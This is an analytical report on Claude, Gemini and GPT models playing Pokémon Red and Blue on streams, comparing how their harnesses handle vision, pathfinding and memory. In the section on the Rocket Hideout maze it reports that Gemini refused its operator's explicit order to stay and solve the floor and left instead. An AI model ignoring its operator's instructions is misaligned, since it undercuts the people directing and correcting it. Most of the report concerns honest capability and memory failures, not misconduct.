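# Claude, Gemini and GPT Playing Pokémon: Separating the Model from the Harness

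## The game, the streams and the problem of two things changing at once

Pokémon Red and Pokémon Blue are role-playing games for Nintendo's Game Boy. Since February 2025, several developers have let large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, play these games live on the streaming site Twitch, often for weeks. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro finished Blue in May 2025. Anthropic's Claude, which had started earlier, finished Red only in May 2026. These dates alone don't show which model plays better, because the two played through very different harnesses. A harness is the software around a model that gives it the game state and tools, manages its memory and executes its moves.

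### The game

Red and Blue are the same game except for a few creatures, called Pokémon, that appear in only one of them. The player explores the region of Kanto, catches Pokémon and fights other trainers with a team of up to six. Fights are turn-based and controlled through menus. Eight towns have a Gym, and beating its Leader earns a badge. The eight badges give access to the Indigo Plateau, where the player has to defeat four strong trainers, called the Elite Four, and then the Champion. Losing a fight does not end the game; the character returns to a healing station, called a Pokémon Center, with its badges and items intact. A model can therefore be lost for a week and still be playing.

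Mazes give the models more trouble than fights do. Mt. Moon, a cave whose floors connect by ladders, comes between the first and second badges. The Rocket Hideout, a criminal gang's basement under a casino, comes around the fourth. Some of its floor tiles make the character slide until something stops it, and its lift needs a key that a gang member drops. Silph Co. is an eleven-storey office tower full of locked doors and teleport pads, and the Gym next to it stays shut until the player drives the gang out. On Cinnabar Island, a ruined mansion hides the key to the seventh Gym, and its switches open some doors while closing others. Victory Road, which comes after the eighth badge, is a cave where the player pushes boulders onto floor switches to open barriers. Most players reach these places in this order, though it can vary in the middle of the game.

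The player also has to run errands between the mazes. The road south from the second Gym stays closed until the player has visited an inventor named Bill. Reaching Cinnabar Island normally requires a move that lets a Pokémon carry the player across water. The player gets that move in the Safari Zone, a park that visitors must leave after a fixed number of steps.

### Once round the loop

A language model takes in text and images and returns text, so it needs other software, called a harness, to play a game. Joel Zhang, the developer who runs the Gemini stream, describes his harness on the page *Gemini Plays Pokemon* (2025). It takes a screenshot from an emulator, a program that imitates the console, and reads some facts, such as the character's position, directly from the emulated memory. It lays a grid over the screenshot and sends the image and the facts to the model, which either answers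 or hands the problem to a specialised helper. The harness then looks for a button in the reply, presses it, waits for the game to update and takes the next screenshot. Each call to the model is a step, also called an action or a turn on the streams. Depending on the harness, a step may produce one button press or several.

Viewers can see the reasoning in the middle of the loop. On the Claude stream, a paragraph of text came before each button press. Engadget's *Claude isn’t a great Pokémon player, and that’s okay* gave an example in April 2025, in which Claude decided to run from a wild Zubat to save strength. The model receives no input between screenshots, so it does not see the character walk or bump into a tree.

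The model also doesn't remember the previous call, so the harness has to send the history again every time. One user in *Livestream*, a thread on OpenAI's forum about its o3 model playing Pokémon, estimated that a single button press used about 50,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read), most of them repeated from earlier calls. The history keeps growing, but the context window, the amount of text and images a model can take in at one call, does not. The harness therefore has the model write a context summary, a short account that replaces the older messages. Zhang's harness did this roughly every 100 actions, so a run of 30,000 actions would go through about 300 summaries. The Claude harness did it when the conversation passed a maximum number of turns, according to a viewer's reconstruction in *Claude Plays Pokemon*, and it also stored a knowledge base, notes that the model keeps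 outside the conversation. If the model leaves a locked door out of both the summary and the notes, later calls will have no record of it.

### What weeks of play test

In this report, long-run coherence means keeping goals, beliefs and plans consistent and correctable over thousands of steps. Most tests of language models cannot measure it, because they ask one question and grade one answer. Graham Neubig of Carnegie Mellon University drew this contrast in a Wall Street Journal story that Mint carried in January 2026, saying that Pokémon shows reasoning and progress toward a goal over a long period, which is closer to the work people now give these systems. David Hershey, who built the Claude stream, told Engadget that he wanted to see how Claude performs when it has to work "over a very long period of time".

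One of his examples shows such a lapse. Stuck in Mt. Moon on its third run, Claude let its whole team faint on purpose so that the game would put it back at a Pokémon Center. This was a rather clever way to escape, but Claude then wrongly concluded that it had made it through the cave and deleted all its notes on Mt. Moon, which could have corrected the mistake. Another promising run ended in an endless loop because Claude did not work out that it had to talk to Bill.

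Both failures appear as a flat line on a chart of badges, and so does poor vision. Hershey counts Claude's poor reading of the screen among the main reasons it struggles, and a model that mistakes a wall for a path will stall even if its plan is sound. Conversely, a tool that finds the route through a cave can help a model with bad plans advance. A badge count therefore reflects a mix of coherence, vision, navigation, memory tools and luck. It is still useful, since a model that forgot its aims every few hours would be unlikely to collect eight badges, but it doesn't show which of these factors was lacking when progress stopped.

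*Gemini 2.5* (2025), the technical report on that model family, makes a more specific case for coherence. It points out that Gemini could change its goals at will, yet met the long chain of intermediate requirements, including special moves, and became Champion despite "real and hallucinated setbacks". Completing a chain of subgoals is better evidence of coherence than a total. But this judgement comes from the model's makers, and helpers did part of the planning in the run.

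The charts also use different horizontal axes. Anthropic's *Claude's extended thinking* (2025), the announcement that introduced the Pokémon results, plotted milestones (fixed events such as earning a badge) against the number of actions. Google's researchers plotted them against hours, to account for differences in how long models take per action.

### Who runs the streams

Hershey works at Anthropic, where he helps customers build agents, systems that carry out long tasks without supervision. He began the project on the side around June 2024 and returned to it with each major model. The early versions made almost no progress, and Claude 3.0 Sonnet never left the house where the game begins. Claude 3.7 Sonnet beat three Gym Leaders, and in February 2025 Anthropic published the result and the public stream opened. According to the announcement, the model had basic memory, the pixels of the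 screen, and functions for pressing buttons and moving around the screen.

Zhang started the Gemini stream on March 28, 2025. He introduced himself as a software engineer unaffiliated with Google, and chose Blue partly because Claude was already playing Red. Jonathan Verron, a freelance developer, built the stream on which OpenAI's GPT models play. Mint reported that both independent streams later received "some support from the labs themselves", but gave no details. Google's chief executive praised a Gemini win from Zhang's stream at the company's 2025 developer conference. By 2026 Zhang was publishing with a Google DeepMind researcher (Karten, Zhang and colleagues, *Continual Harness*). The Claude stream is a company project, while the other two began independently and moved closer to the companies.

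The two designers' aims matter more for comparing the models than who paid. Hershey wanted a model to face the game with as little preparation and guidance as possible, and he reluctantly added help where Claude could not get by without it. Zhang thought the Claude harness had many shortcomings and wanted to find out how far Gemini could go "if it were given the right tools". He asks readers of his page not to treat the result as a benchmark and says that direct comparison is not possible.

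### Splitting the gap

Karten, Grigsby and colleagues (2026), in *The PokeAgent Challenge*, a standardised test for Pokémon-playing agents, call this a problem of attribution, because it is unclear whether a result comes from the model or the harness. They argue that the earlier streams conflated the two. Nobody can tell from the streams' own figures whether Gemini 3 Pro's finish in 173 hours was better than Claude Opus 4.6 reaching Victory Road.

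When two runs differ in both model and harness, the harness is a confound because it could by itself explain the difference in outcome. Y(model, harness) is the progress a model makes in a harness, for example the number of badges after a fixed number of steps, averaged over many runs. If C is the Claude harness and G is the Gemini harness, the four combinations are Y(Claude, C), Y(Claude, G), Y(Gemini, C) and Y(Gemini, G).

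| | Harness C | Harness G |
|---|---|---|
| **Claude** | Y(Claude, C): observed | Y(Claude, G): empty |
| **Gemini** | Y(Gemini, C): empty | Y(Gemini, G): observed |

The 2025 streams of Claude and Gemini filled only the diagonal cells, each with one or a few runs, although the definition requires an average. In June 2025, Zhang's tentative plans for *Gemini Plays Pokemon* included runs with other models, such as Claude or o3. Running Claude in his harness would have filled the upper right cell.

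The observed gap is Y(Gemini, G) − Y(Claude, C). Adding and subtracting one of the missing cells splits it into a model effect and a harness effect. With Y(Gemini, C) the split is

gap = [Y(Gemini, C) − Y(Claude, C)] + [Y(Gemini, G) − Y(Gemini, C)]

and with Y(Claude, G) it is

gap = [Y(Gemini, G) − Y(Claude, G)] + [Y(Claude, G) − Y(Claude, C)].

In both lines the first bracket is the model effect and the second is the harness effect. The upper line measures the model effect inside the Claude harness, and the lower line measures it inside the Gemini harness. These two model effects are equal only when Y(Gemini, G) − Y(Claude, G) − Y(Gemini, C) + Y(Claude, C) equals zero. Any other value is an interaction, meaning that the harness effect depends on which model is using the harness.

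Suppose Claude earns 3 badges in its own harness and Gemini earns 8 in its own, a gap of 5. The table shows three invented sets of results for the two missing combinations, Claude in Gemini's harness and Gemini in Claude's. All three are consistent with what viewers saw.

| Invented case | Y(Gemini, C) | Y(Claude, G) | Split through Y(Gemini, C) | Split through Y(Claude, G) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
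| Harness does most | 4 | 7 | model 1, harness 4 | model 1, harness 4 |
| Model does most | 7 | 4 | model 4, harness 1 | model 4, harness 1 |
| The two interact | 4 | 4 | model 1, harness 4 | model 4, harness 1 |

Claude with Gemini's tools would nearly have caught up if the harness explains most of the gap, but the tools hardly mattered if the model does. In the last row, swapping only the model adds one badge, swapping only the harness adds one, and swapping both adds five, so three badges come from changing the two together. Averaging over the order of the swaps would credit the model and the harness with 2.5 badges each, but that split is a convention and doesn't predict either missing cell.

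The last row is probably the realistic one. An anonymous experimenter who ran three models on Pokémon Red wrote in *Research Notes* that "the scaffold is there to address limitations in what the model can do" ("scaffold" being another word for harness). A text description of the walls, for example, helps a model that cannot read them off the screen much more than one that can. Zhang also changed his harness during the first run when Gemini had trouble, so it fits Gemini's weaknesses in particular and might have helped Claude less. Measurements by Karten and colleagues also look like an interaction. On the opening stretch of a later game, Pokémon Emerald, frontier models with no harness completed effectively nothing, so there was no difference between them to see, but inside one shared harness their finishing times differed by hours. This is a short stretch of a different game, and it shows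 only that the size of a model effect can depend on the harness.

### Are these natural experiments?

In a natural experiment, circumstances outside the researcher's control expose similar subjects to different conditions, for reasons unrelated to how the subjects would have fared anyway. The textbook case is John Snow's study of cholera in London in the 1850s. Two companies supplied water to houses on the same streets, one of them from a cleaner stretch of the Thames, and few households had chosen their company with cholera in mind. Snow could therefore compare deaths nearly as if he had assigned the water supply himself.

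A comparison of the Claude and Gemini streams does not qualify as a natural experiment. Each model's operator built its harness, so no outside event assigned the harnesses. The operators also changed the harnesses in response to the outcome, which the definition excludes. When Anthropic relaunched its stream with Claude 4 on May 22, 2025, Zhang restarted Gemini's second run so that viewers could watch both from the same starting point, but the harnesses remained as different as before.

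Comparisons within one stream come closer to isolating the model's effect. Hershey has made a habit of trying each major model on the same Pokémon game, and Anthropic does not time its releases by progress in that game. A new Claude therefore inherits the existing harness at a point that has little to do with how the previous model was playing. The quality of the comparison depends on how much of the harness Hershey changed between models. It also depends on luck, since a model that loses a week in a cave may do quite differently on a second attempt.

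## How the harnesses show the screen and find the way

The Claude and Gemini harnesses of spring 2025 had nearly the same list of features, but they divided the work of seeing and route-finding between software and model quite differently. Most of the argument about the two runs is about that division. *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?*, an April 2025 LessWrong post, lists the features. Both harnesses gave the model an annotated screenshot and facts read from the console's memory, and let it save text, press buttons and call a route-finding tool. Both also summarised old history and occasionally had a second copy of the model criticise the player.

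Neither developer had published his stream's full code by then, though Hershey had released a cut-down version. The fullest accounts of the harnesses are a viewer's description of the first Claude stream in *Claude Plays Pokemon*, Zhang's page *Gemini Plays Pokemon*, and *Gemini 2.5*, which covers Zhang's harness in its finished form. Both harnesses kept changing, so a feature these accounts describe may have been missing on a given day in April.

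### What came with each screenshot

The game's world is a grid of square tiles, and the Game Boy's screen shows ten across and nine down, with the character near the middle. Both harnesses marked this grid on the picture so that the model could refer to tiles by their coordinates. Claude's harness also coloured blocked tiles red and walkable tiles cyan. Zhang used a patch that redraws the graphics in the style of the next generation of Pokémon games, so the two models saw different artwork.

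Even with such markings, the models read the screen poorly. *Research Notes* tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 in the bedroom where the game begins, using a harness adapted from Hershey's published code. The models usually walked straight to the bed or a plant, confident that it was the staircase, then wandered for 50 to 70 actions or more until they found the real one by chance. They could not tell where they could walk without the coloured tiles, and even with them they sometimes tried to go through a red square. A later version of the harness, published that April as *Open Source LLM Pokémon Scaffold*, replaces the colours with words printed on the tiles, such as "Impassable", because the models seemed to do better when information was in the exact spot where they needed it.

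The Claude harness also sent text taken from game memory, which gave the name of the area, the character's coordinates, the money, badges and items, and each Pokémon's level, health and moves. One commenter in *Show HN*, a thread on the forum Hacker News, pointed out that the game stores each area only as a number, so a name like "MT MOON B1F" has to come from a table that somebody added. When the experimenter left out the area name, the models made up a location and carried on from there. When it was included, they sometimes reasoned that it must be wrong, until the prompt told them to trust it absolutely.

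Zhang's harness sent similar information and added a map. As the character explored, the harness recorded each tile's coordinates, its type (ground, water, grass, "cuttable", "spinner" and so on), whether it led to another area, and how often the character had been there. Unexplored tiles stayed blank. Gemini received the map as text, and viewers saw it as the minimap above the game.

That text gave Gemini most of the information it needed. Zhang removed the images for one portion of the game, and according to *Gemini 2.5* the model played roughly as well without them. Google's researchers give no figures for this test, so the difference could be large. Still, the result makes Gemini's win poor evidence about its vision, and the researchers concede that it struggled to use the raw pixels.

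| | Claude received | Claude had to work out | Gemini received | Gemini had to work out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Position** | Area name and coordinates | Nothing | Area and coordinates | Nothing |
| **Visible tiles** | Walkable or blocked | What each obstacle, person or building was | Type of each tile, with doors and stairs labelled | Very little |
| **Wider map** | Nothing | The layout beyond the screen | Text map of every explored tile | What lay in the blank parts |
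| **Short walks** | Navigator | Which visible tile to walk to | No automatic tool | The button presses |
| **Long routes** | Nothing | The whole route, one screen at a time | Pathfinder, a second Gemini | Where to go, and when to ask for a route |
| **Boulder puzzles** | Nothing | Everything | Boulder helper, a second Gemini | When to ask for help |

### From the picture to the button

Suppose the character stands in a cave and a ladder is two tiles to its right, behind a rock wall that ends a little further down. The harness sends Claude its instructions, notes and recent history, followed by the newest screenshot with its coordinates and the text block. Claude writes a paragraph of reasoning, then either lists buttons, such as "down, down, right", or calls the navigator with the ladder's coordinates. The navigator is ordinary code that reads the tile data, finds the shortest walkable route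 and sends the matching button presses to the emulator. The harness then returns a new screenshot. If Claude has misread the grid and names a tile inside the rock, it gets an error message instead, such as "No valid path found", and has to pick again.

In Zhang's harness, Gemini receives the screenshot, the facts from memory and the text map, which labels the wall and the ladder. It can write the sequence of button presses itself, which the harness carries out with a short delay after each one. Or it can call the pathfinder, a separate instance of Gemini with its own prompt, which uses the map to work out a route. Neither option uses ordinary code to find the route.

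The delay between button presses once left Gemini trapped on a single tile for four hours. On a sloping road that pushes the character south, two tiles have a way out only to the north. A person can escape them by pressing buttons quickly, but Zhang's harness couldn't press fast enough. Gemini eventually escaped by using a move that flies the player to a town. Google's researchers reasonably admire this solution, but the harness created the obstacle.

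### Breadth-first search, worked by code and in prose

The usual method for such a route is breadth-first search, which spreads out from the start one move at a time. Write 0 on the start, then 1 on every open tile next to it, then 2 on every open tile next to a 1 that has no number yet, and continue until the goal has a number. The goal's number is the length of the shortest route, because any tile within reach in fewer moves already has a smaller one. Here is the search on the cave with the ladder:

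| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | 2 | 1 | wall | | |
| **Row 2** | 1 | 0 (start) | wall | 6 (ladder) | |
| **Row 3** | 2 | 1 | wall | 5 | 6 |
| **Row 4** | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

Tracing back from the ladder through numbers that fall by one each time, then reversing that path, gives the route: down, down, right, right, up, up. The ladder is two tiles away in a straight line but six on foot. A player who always tries to get closer to it will push against the wall.

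For spinners, the sliding tiles found in places like the Rocket Hideout, the only change is that a spinner's neighbour is the tile where the slide ends. If the tile in column 1, row 4 pushed the character right to the edge, column 5 of that row would get a 3 instead of a 5.

Ordinary code does this easily, and the navigator does it on every call. *Open Source LLM Pokémon Scaffold* leaves the model slightly more to do. Its code draws a text map that labels each tile with the number of moves needed to reach it, much like the table above, and the model has to use the numbers. The pathfinder has to write out the whole search in words, keeping track of which tiles it has numbered and which are walls. One mistake can make every later number wrong, so its prompt also includes an instruction to check the finished path against the map.

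Descriptions of the pathfinder's prompt differ on how closely it dictated the search method. According to a note on Zhang's Twitch channel, quoted in the LessWrong post, the prompt had Gemini simulate breadth-first search (BFS). *Gemini Plays Pokemon*, as archived in June, mentions "algorithms like BFS" but leaves the choice to the model, and according to *Gemini 2.5* the prompt doesn't name an algorithm. Zhang may have loosened the prompt over time. The pathfinder often worked with more than 100,000 tokens of context and found routes of up to 50 actions, and in extreme cases 150.

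### The maze on B3F

B3F is the third basement floor of the Rocket Hideout. An item and the correct staircase both look close by to the south, but the player can only reach them by a long detour over spinner tiles. Google's researchers call this a "topological trap" because the player is drawn towards the goal but has to start by moving away from it. Gemini got so confused there that Zhang told it outright to stay on the floor and solve the maze, but it refused and left.

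On April 14, 2025, Zhang gave Gemini the pathfinder, and Gemini solved the maze. *Gemini 2.5* reports that the pathfinder can do this in a single attempt. The pathfinder used the same model that had been lost the day before. Gemini could evidently find the route when it had to produce all of it at once from a map, with nothing else to think about, but it failed when it chose a few moves at a time and the staircase kept looking close. *Gemini 2.5* adds that this approach works only if the context is not too long.

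The Claude run was still stuck much earlier in the game, so we can only infer how its navigator would have performed on B3F. Claude could choose only tiles on the screen, at most five to the right and four in any other direction. It would have had to cross the floor in stages, choosing each stop without a full map. If it chose a tile beside the staircase and no walkable path led there, it would have learned from an error message that the direct way was blocked, but not how to go around. Nothing in the viewer's account of the navigator suggests that it allowed for spinner tiles.

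### Pushing boulders

Victory Road needs a different kind of search because the player changes the maze by pushing boulders. The character can't pull a boulder, so one pushed into a corner is stuck there. The search has to track the positions of the character and the boulders together. On a hypothetical floor with 100 open tiles, the character alone can be in 100 places. With one boulder there are 100 × 99 = 9,900 arrangements, and with two identical boulders there are 485,100.

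Gemini solved two of the four puzzles in Victory Road without special help but made slow progress on the third and fourth. Zhang then added the boulder helper, another instance of Gemini with a prompt that describes how boulders move and what a solution should look like. The helper simulates sequences of pushes in text and returns one that works, and it solved some of the harder puzzles on the first try. Zhang writes that Gemini could occasionally succeed without it, but less reliably. Gemini wrote most of the prompts for both helpers.

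### The tree Claude could not pick out

Small trees block some paths, and the player can remove them with a move called Cut. They look a little different from the ordinary trees that form the edges of the map. Claude had managed to cut the small tree in front of the third Gym, a tree that stands more or less alone. The next one it needed to cut stood among ordinary trees, and *Research Notes* reports that Claude couldn't tell them apart.

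By April 19, the Claude run had reached about 215,000 actions. Its last notable gain, a move that lights dark caves, came at about action 118,000. After that, Claude repeatedly tried to cross Mt. Moon, got stuck, had a Pokémon dig back to the entrance and started again. The experimenter counted more than 100 of these loops.

Gemini didn't have to recognise the tree, because Zhang's harness read the tile's type from game memory and labelled it "cuttable" on the map. Claude's overlay marked only blocked tiles, so the tree presumably had the same red square as the blocked tiles around it. The experimenter suggested that this one tree might be the whole reason Gemini had got further, but had not yet tested whether Gemini could recognise it without help. The label may not have been there yet when Gemini first came to such a tree, since *Gemini 2.5* describes only the final version of the harness.

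If the experimenter was right, one word on a map accounted for weeks of difference between the streams. But poor vision doesn't explain everything, because a player that kept good track of what it had already tried would have given up on Mt. Moon long before the hundredth attempt.

### Which route tool helped more

*Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?* calls Claude's route tool "(arguably)" the better one. It always works if the model names a valid tile. Gemini mostly steered by itself, and its pathfinder was another language model attempting a task that is very hard for language models. Zhang also notes on his page that Gemini has no automatic navigation tool like Claude's.

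A commenter under the post disagreed strongly. The navigator reaches only visible tiles, so the model still has to know roughly where it is going, and models that try to walk through walls usually don't know that. Gemini's pathfinder can plan a route to a point halfway across the map. The commenter thought that having a language model do the planning was not much of a handicap, because the prompt spelled out the algorithm. Gemini could use the pathfinder only on tiles it had already explored, but it could probably cross a familiar maze in one or two turns, while Claude might need all day.

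The two sides disagree about whether the models had more trouble walking around obstacles, where the navigator was the better help, or choosing a destination ten screens away, where the pathfinder was. Claude's record favours the commenter, since it spent 78 hours in Mt. Moon on the stream's second run with the navigator available throughout. The experimenter also found that Claude rarely called the navigator, even after the screenshot showed coordinates, and that the navigator mainly made the game go faster for people watching. But in support of the other side, the experimenter also noted that the navigator was hiding much of Claude's weakness in spatial reasoning on the public stream.

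The commenter probably gave the pathfinder too much credit. It depends heavily on the model inside it, and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash often failed to find even simpler paths. It also helps only when the model playing the game calls it. Google's researchers describe stretches when Gemini's team was weak, its reasoning turned to something like panic, and it stopped using the pathfinder entirely. The pathfinder also could not have planned any route without the map, which ordinary code had assembled from game memory. Claude's harness had no such map, and adding one might have helped more than swapping the route tools.

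### Shorter mazes, fewer chances to forget

The commenter added that after spending all day in a maze, a model forgets what it had planned to do next. A navigation aid can therefore make a model look more coherent without improving its memory.

Some invented numbers show how large this effect could be. Suppose the model writes a summary every 100 actions, as in Zhang's harness, and each summary has a 95 percent chance of keeping the reason for entering the maze. A model that gets through in 30 actions writes at most one summary, so it comes out with its plan at least 95 percent of the time. A model with the same memory that needs 3,000 actions writes 30 summaries, and its chance is 0.95^30, or about 21 percent. Real models can recover a lost plan from their notes or from the game, which narrows the gap, but a wrong belief picked up on the way widens it.

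The pathfinder also turns a long task into a short one. A model that crosses B3F a few steps at a time has to stick to an unattractive detour for hundreds of actions, which tests its coherence. When the pathfinder plans the entire route in one call, the maze becomes a hard puzzle with one answer. Gemini still has to remember why it wanted the staircase, but it no longer has to resist walking straight towards it.

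### What counts as fair help

Hershey kept his harness simple. The LessWrong post quotes him saying that he had tried not to "hyper engineer" it and that it would be trivial to write a better program for beating Pokémon with Claude somewhere inside it. The post questions whether that would be trivial, but mentions that a small neural network, trained for the purpose by trial and error, had beaten Red that February. Developers can beat the game if they are free to build whatever they need, so the reason for trying a general language model is that it wasn't built to play.

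Zhang defended giving the model more help on the grounds that people build mental maps as they play and current language models can't, so the minimap makes up for a missing ability. Briefly's *Why Google Gemini's Pokemon success isn't all it's cracked up to be* quotes a similar comparison about walls: a person sees at once that a building is a building, which is "pretty challenging for Claude to understand". The argument is good up to a point, but a map copied from game memory has none of the gaps and mistakes of a person's mental map, so the minimap gives the model more than a person has.

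He considered supplying an outside walkthrough but decided against it because he thought it unfair, and he says he gave no hints for particular places. The one exception he lists is telling Gemini to talk twice to the gang member who drops the lift key, because of a bug in the game. His order to stay on B3F and solve the maze seems inconsistent with that claim, even though Gemini ignored the order. The Decoder's *Google's reasoning LLM Gemini 2.5 Pro beats Pokémon Blue* also reports that he sometimes stepped in to limit the use of escape items or correct glitches.

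*Research Notes* proposes that help is fair if it works around things the model clearly isn't built for, such as long-term memory and good vision, and leaves the reasoning and decisions to the model. Zhang's map is acceptable under this rule, and arguably so is the pathfinder, since Gemini does the planning. The navigator, which is part of the sparser harness, is harder to justify because code does the planning. *Research Notes* does not apply the rule strictly, though. It considers adding a separate "Navigation Claude" with a map and a goal, partly because getting through Mt. Moon might otherwise take 50,000 steps and cost about $1,500.

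According to the LessWrong post, Pokémon is a good test only if models can play mostly without specialised tools. One commenter called it "gatekeep-y" to expect a harness like Claude's and thought getting so far with fairly light help was still a win. It was a win, but Zhang had added the pathfinder and the boulder helper where Gemini had stalled, so part of the credit belongs to Zhang, who was watching and could step in.

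## How the harnesses keep memory, and how memory goes wrong

Neither harness could show its model a whole playthrough. Claude's context window held 200,000 tokens, far fewer than a run produces. Gemini 2.5 Pro can take in more than a million, but Zhang's harness summarised the run's history well before that limit. Both models therefore played largely from text they had written earlier about events they could no longer look up, so a mistake in that text could last for days.

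### Notes and summaries on the Claude stream

According to a viewer's reconstruction of the first public stream, Claude's knowledge base had four sections: current status, game progress, current objectives and inventory. Claude could add, edit or delete entries with a tool, and the harness put the whole knowledge base into every call. According to Anthropic, the prompt reminded Claude to use these notes and not to trust its own knowledge of the game.

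Each context summary covered the latest discoveries, battles and objectives in detail, though the viewer does not show how many turns triggered one. The harness put the summary at the start of a new history and left the knowledge base unchanged. A second model call, the critic, then checked the knowledge base for contradictions, outdated entries and gaps, and sent its comments to Claude, which had to make the corrections itself.

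Errors got into the notes easily. In one entry, Claude wrote that it was in front of the Pokémon Center in Cerulean City and planned to go in and heal its team. It was actually in front of an ordinary house, and it found this out a few steps later when nothing happened at the door. That error was harmless because Claude discovered it quickly. A false note that a wall has no opening is more dangerous, because Claude won't discover the error unless it goes back and tries the right spot.

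Hershey changed this system for later Claude models, which kept their notes in files. He limited the files for a while to prevent mistakes, but by the time Claude Opus 4.7 played, he had lifted the limits, removed the critic, and added a tool for storing screenshots.

### Gemini's summaries of summaries

Zhang's harness kept more layers of memory. *Gemini 2.5* reports that the 100-turn summaries accumulated in the context, and that every 1,000 turns Gemini compressed them again. Gemini also kept a list of three main goals (primary, secondary and tertiary) and several extra ones for contingency plans, preparation, exploration and team composition. Every 25 turns, another instance of the model with its own prompt, called Guidance Gemini, read the same context as the player and tried to point out hallucinations and other errors.

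| | Claude stream, early 2025 | Gemini stream, mid-2025 |
|---|---|---|
| **When the history goes** | After a maximum number of turns | Every 100 turns |
| **What replaces it** | One new summary | A summary added to the older ones, with all of them compressed every 1,000 turns |
| **What the model maintains** | Knowledge base in four sections | Three main goals and several extra ones |
| **When the critic comes in** | After each summary | Every 25 turns |
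| **What the critic reads** | The knowledge base | Everything the player reads |
| **Record of places visited** | Whatever Claude writes down | Map from game memory, with visit counts |

The last row matters for coherence as well as navigation. False beliefs could not get into Gemini's map. Claude had to write down the coordinates of shops and exits itself, so its notes had to cover more and could be wrong in more ways.

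Keeping the old summaries also makes a plan harder to lose, but it does the same for a false belief. In the earlier maze example, a plan had about a 21 percent chance of surviving 3,000 turns, assuming each summary replaced the last one. In Zhang's finished harness, a plan made at the start goes through one summary and then three compressions, at turns 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000. If it has the same 95 percent chance of surviving each step, its chance of surviving all four is 0.95^4, or about 81 percent.

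The goals sometimes held up very well. In one run, after losing to Misty, the second Gym Leader, Gemini spent more than 24 hours training a Pikachu and a Bellsprout by about 25 levels in total, then went back and beat her. The harness summarized the history every 100 turns, so no single stretch of it could have covered all that training.

### How far to trust the accounts

The evidence for how memory fails is weaker than the evidence for how the harnesses work. Google's researchers got the harness design from Zhang, and the failures they list don't flatter their model, which is a reason to believe they happened. But the researchers give examples without counts, so a reader can't tell whether a failure took up 1 percent of the run or 20 percent.

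The accounts of Claude come mainly from people who watched the stream for months. They could read the reasoning and many of the notes on screen, and they have no stake in Anthropic's product. But they remember the funny and infuriating moments best, and rarely had complete logs to check their recollections against. Both groups had to infer causes from what they saw, because nobody replayed the same moment with a different memory.

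### A false belief in the notes

Gemini's best-documented delusion was that it needed an item called TEA, which doesn't exist in Red and Blue. In those games, a thirsty guard lets the player pass in exchange for a drink from a vending machine. In the remakes, FireRed and LeafGreen, the guard wants TEA instead. Gemini made this mistake several times and spent many hours looking for the TEA or trying to give it to the guard.

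Google's researchers call the general problem "context poisoning". A false statement gets into Gemini's goals and summaries, and its repetition in several places makes it hard to remove. It can also lead to drastic plans, such as letting the whole team faint to escape an area, which Claude had also tried in Mt. Moon.

The tea must have come from the model, since nothing in Pokémon Blue mentions it, and the memory system can only explain why the mistake lasted. For the second run, Zhang told Gemini to play as if completely new to the game and to disregard what it knew about events and item locations. Several hallucinations from other games did not come back. The researchers think the instruction at least partly worked, though it may also have kept Gemini from using knowledge that would have helped. The second run also used a newer version of Gemini 2.5 Pro and the finished harness, which could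 explain some of the improvement.

Emulators can save the exact state of a game, so a cleaner test is possible. An experimenter could save the moment when Gemini is looking for tea and replay it many times, deleting every mention of tea from the goals and summaries in half of the runs. If Gemini soon looks for tea again in those runs, cleaning its memory won't help much, because the model keeps producing the idea. If it doesn't, the written record was causing it to keep looking.

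False notes seem to have ended the first run on the Claude stream. One viewer said that by the end the knowledge base consisted almost entirely of falsehoods about how far Claude had got and how to get further, and called stopping the run a mercy killing. It's hard to divide the blame between the model and the harness. Claude wrote the falsehoods, the harness included them in every call, and the critic that was supposed to clean them up failed to do so.

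*I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased* describes a simpler case, in which the harness gives the model only screenshots and its own notes. The model rewrites all its notes each time it updates them. The harness shows it the notes every turn and compresses the history every 20 turns. In an early run, a small model on the developer's own computer wrote "All movement directions fail" in its notes. It relied on this note over the live screen for more than 1,800 turns, until the developer gave up on the run.

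The developer then added a rule to the prompt saying that notes are the model's past guesses and that a claim that the game has frozen should be tested again. Claude Fable 5, a much stronger model that Anthropic released in 2026, later played in this harness and got past its mistakes. But the rule was already in place, so both the model and the memory instructions had changed. Running the small model with the rule and Fable 5 without it would cover the two missing combinations. Another useful test would be to give several models the same false note and count the turns until each drops it. Models probably differ a lot, given that o3 got stuck in another harness because it would not give up its own earlier claims.

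### Repeating what is already written

As Gemini's context grew well beyond 100,000 tokens, the model tended to repeat actions from its history and made fewer new plans. Google's researchers call this observation anecdotal and distinguish it from finding a fact in a long text, which Gemini 2.5 Pro does well on tests. A model can evidently look up what it did 300 turns ago and still not conclude that it should do something else.

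Viewers saw little sign that Claude 3.7 Sonnet used anything older than the last few messages, even when its context held much more. Its notes, however, seemed to lead it back to old places, much as Gemini's long history led it to repeat old actions. One viewer noticed that Claude favoured places its notes mentioned often. It once reached a ladder it had rarely seen, then ran back to one it had seen hundreds of times to check whether that one led anywhere. It had also written that it had "THOROUGHLY confirmed NO passages" through a barrier to the east, but it tried the barrier again whenever it saw it.

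If this is right, a note can lead a model to a place even when the note rules that place out. That would hurt exploration, because a model writes most about the places where it is stuck. The problem would come from both the model, which reacts to how often a place appears, and the harness, which lets so much text about one place build up.

The effects of a history's length and its content are easy to confuse. A long history often includes a long period when the model was stuck, which gives it many repeated actions to copy. To separate the two effects, an experimenter could put Gemini in the same position with two histories of equal length, one full of varied progress and one full of loops. If Gemini repeated itself after both, that would mean it handles long contexts badly. If it did so only after the loops, the harness could fix much of the problem by removing failed attempts.

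Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) includes a comparison of this kind outside Pokémon. It reports results on BrowseComp, a test of finding hard-to-locate facts on the web, with compaction, the company's term for having Claude summarise its own past context. Sonnet 4.5 scored 43 percent whatever compaction budget it had, which suggests that it couldn't benefit from a bigger one. Opus 4.5 reached 68 percent and Opus 4.6 reached 84 percent "with the same setup". The gap between the models is harder to interpret, because the newer ones are presumably better at searching too.

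Anthropic also changed the memory while keeping the model fixed. Giving Sonnet 4.5 a folder for notes raised its score on BrowseComp-Plus, a related web search test, from 60.4 to 67.2 percent. The harness caused that gain, but a web search is far shorter than a Pokémon run and leaves fewer chances for a bad note to do damage.

### When the party is in danger

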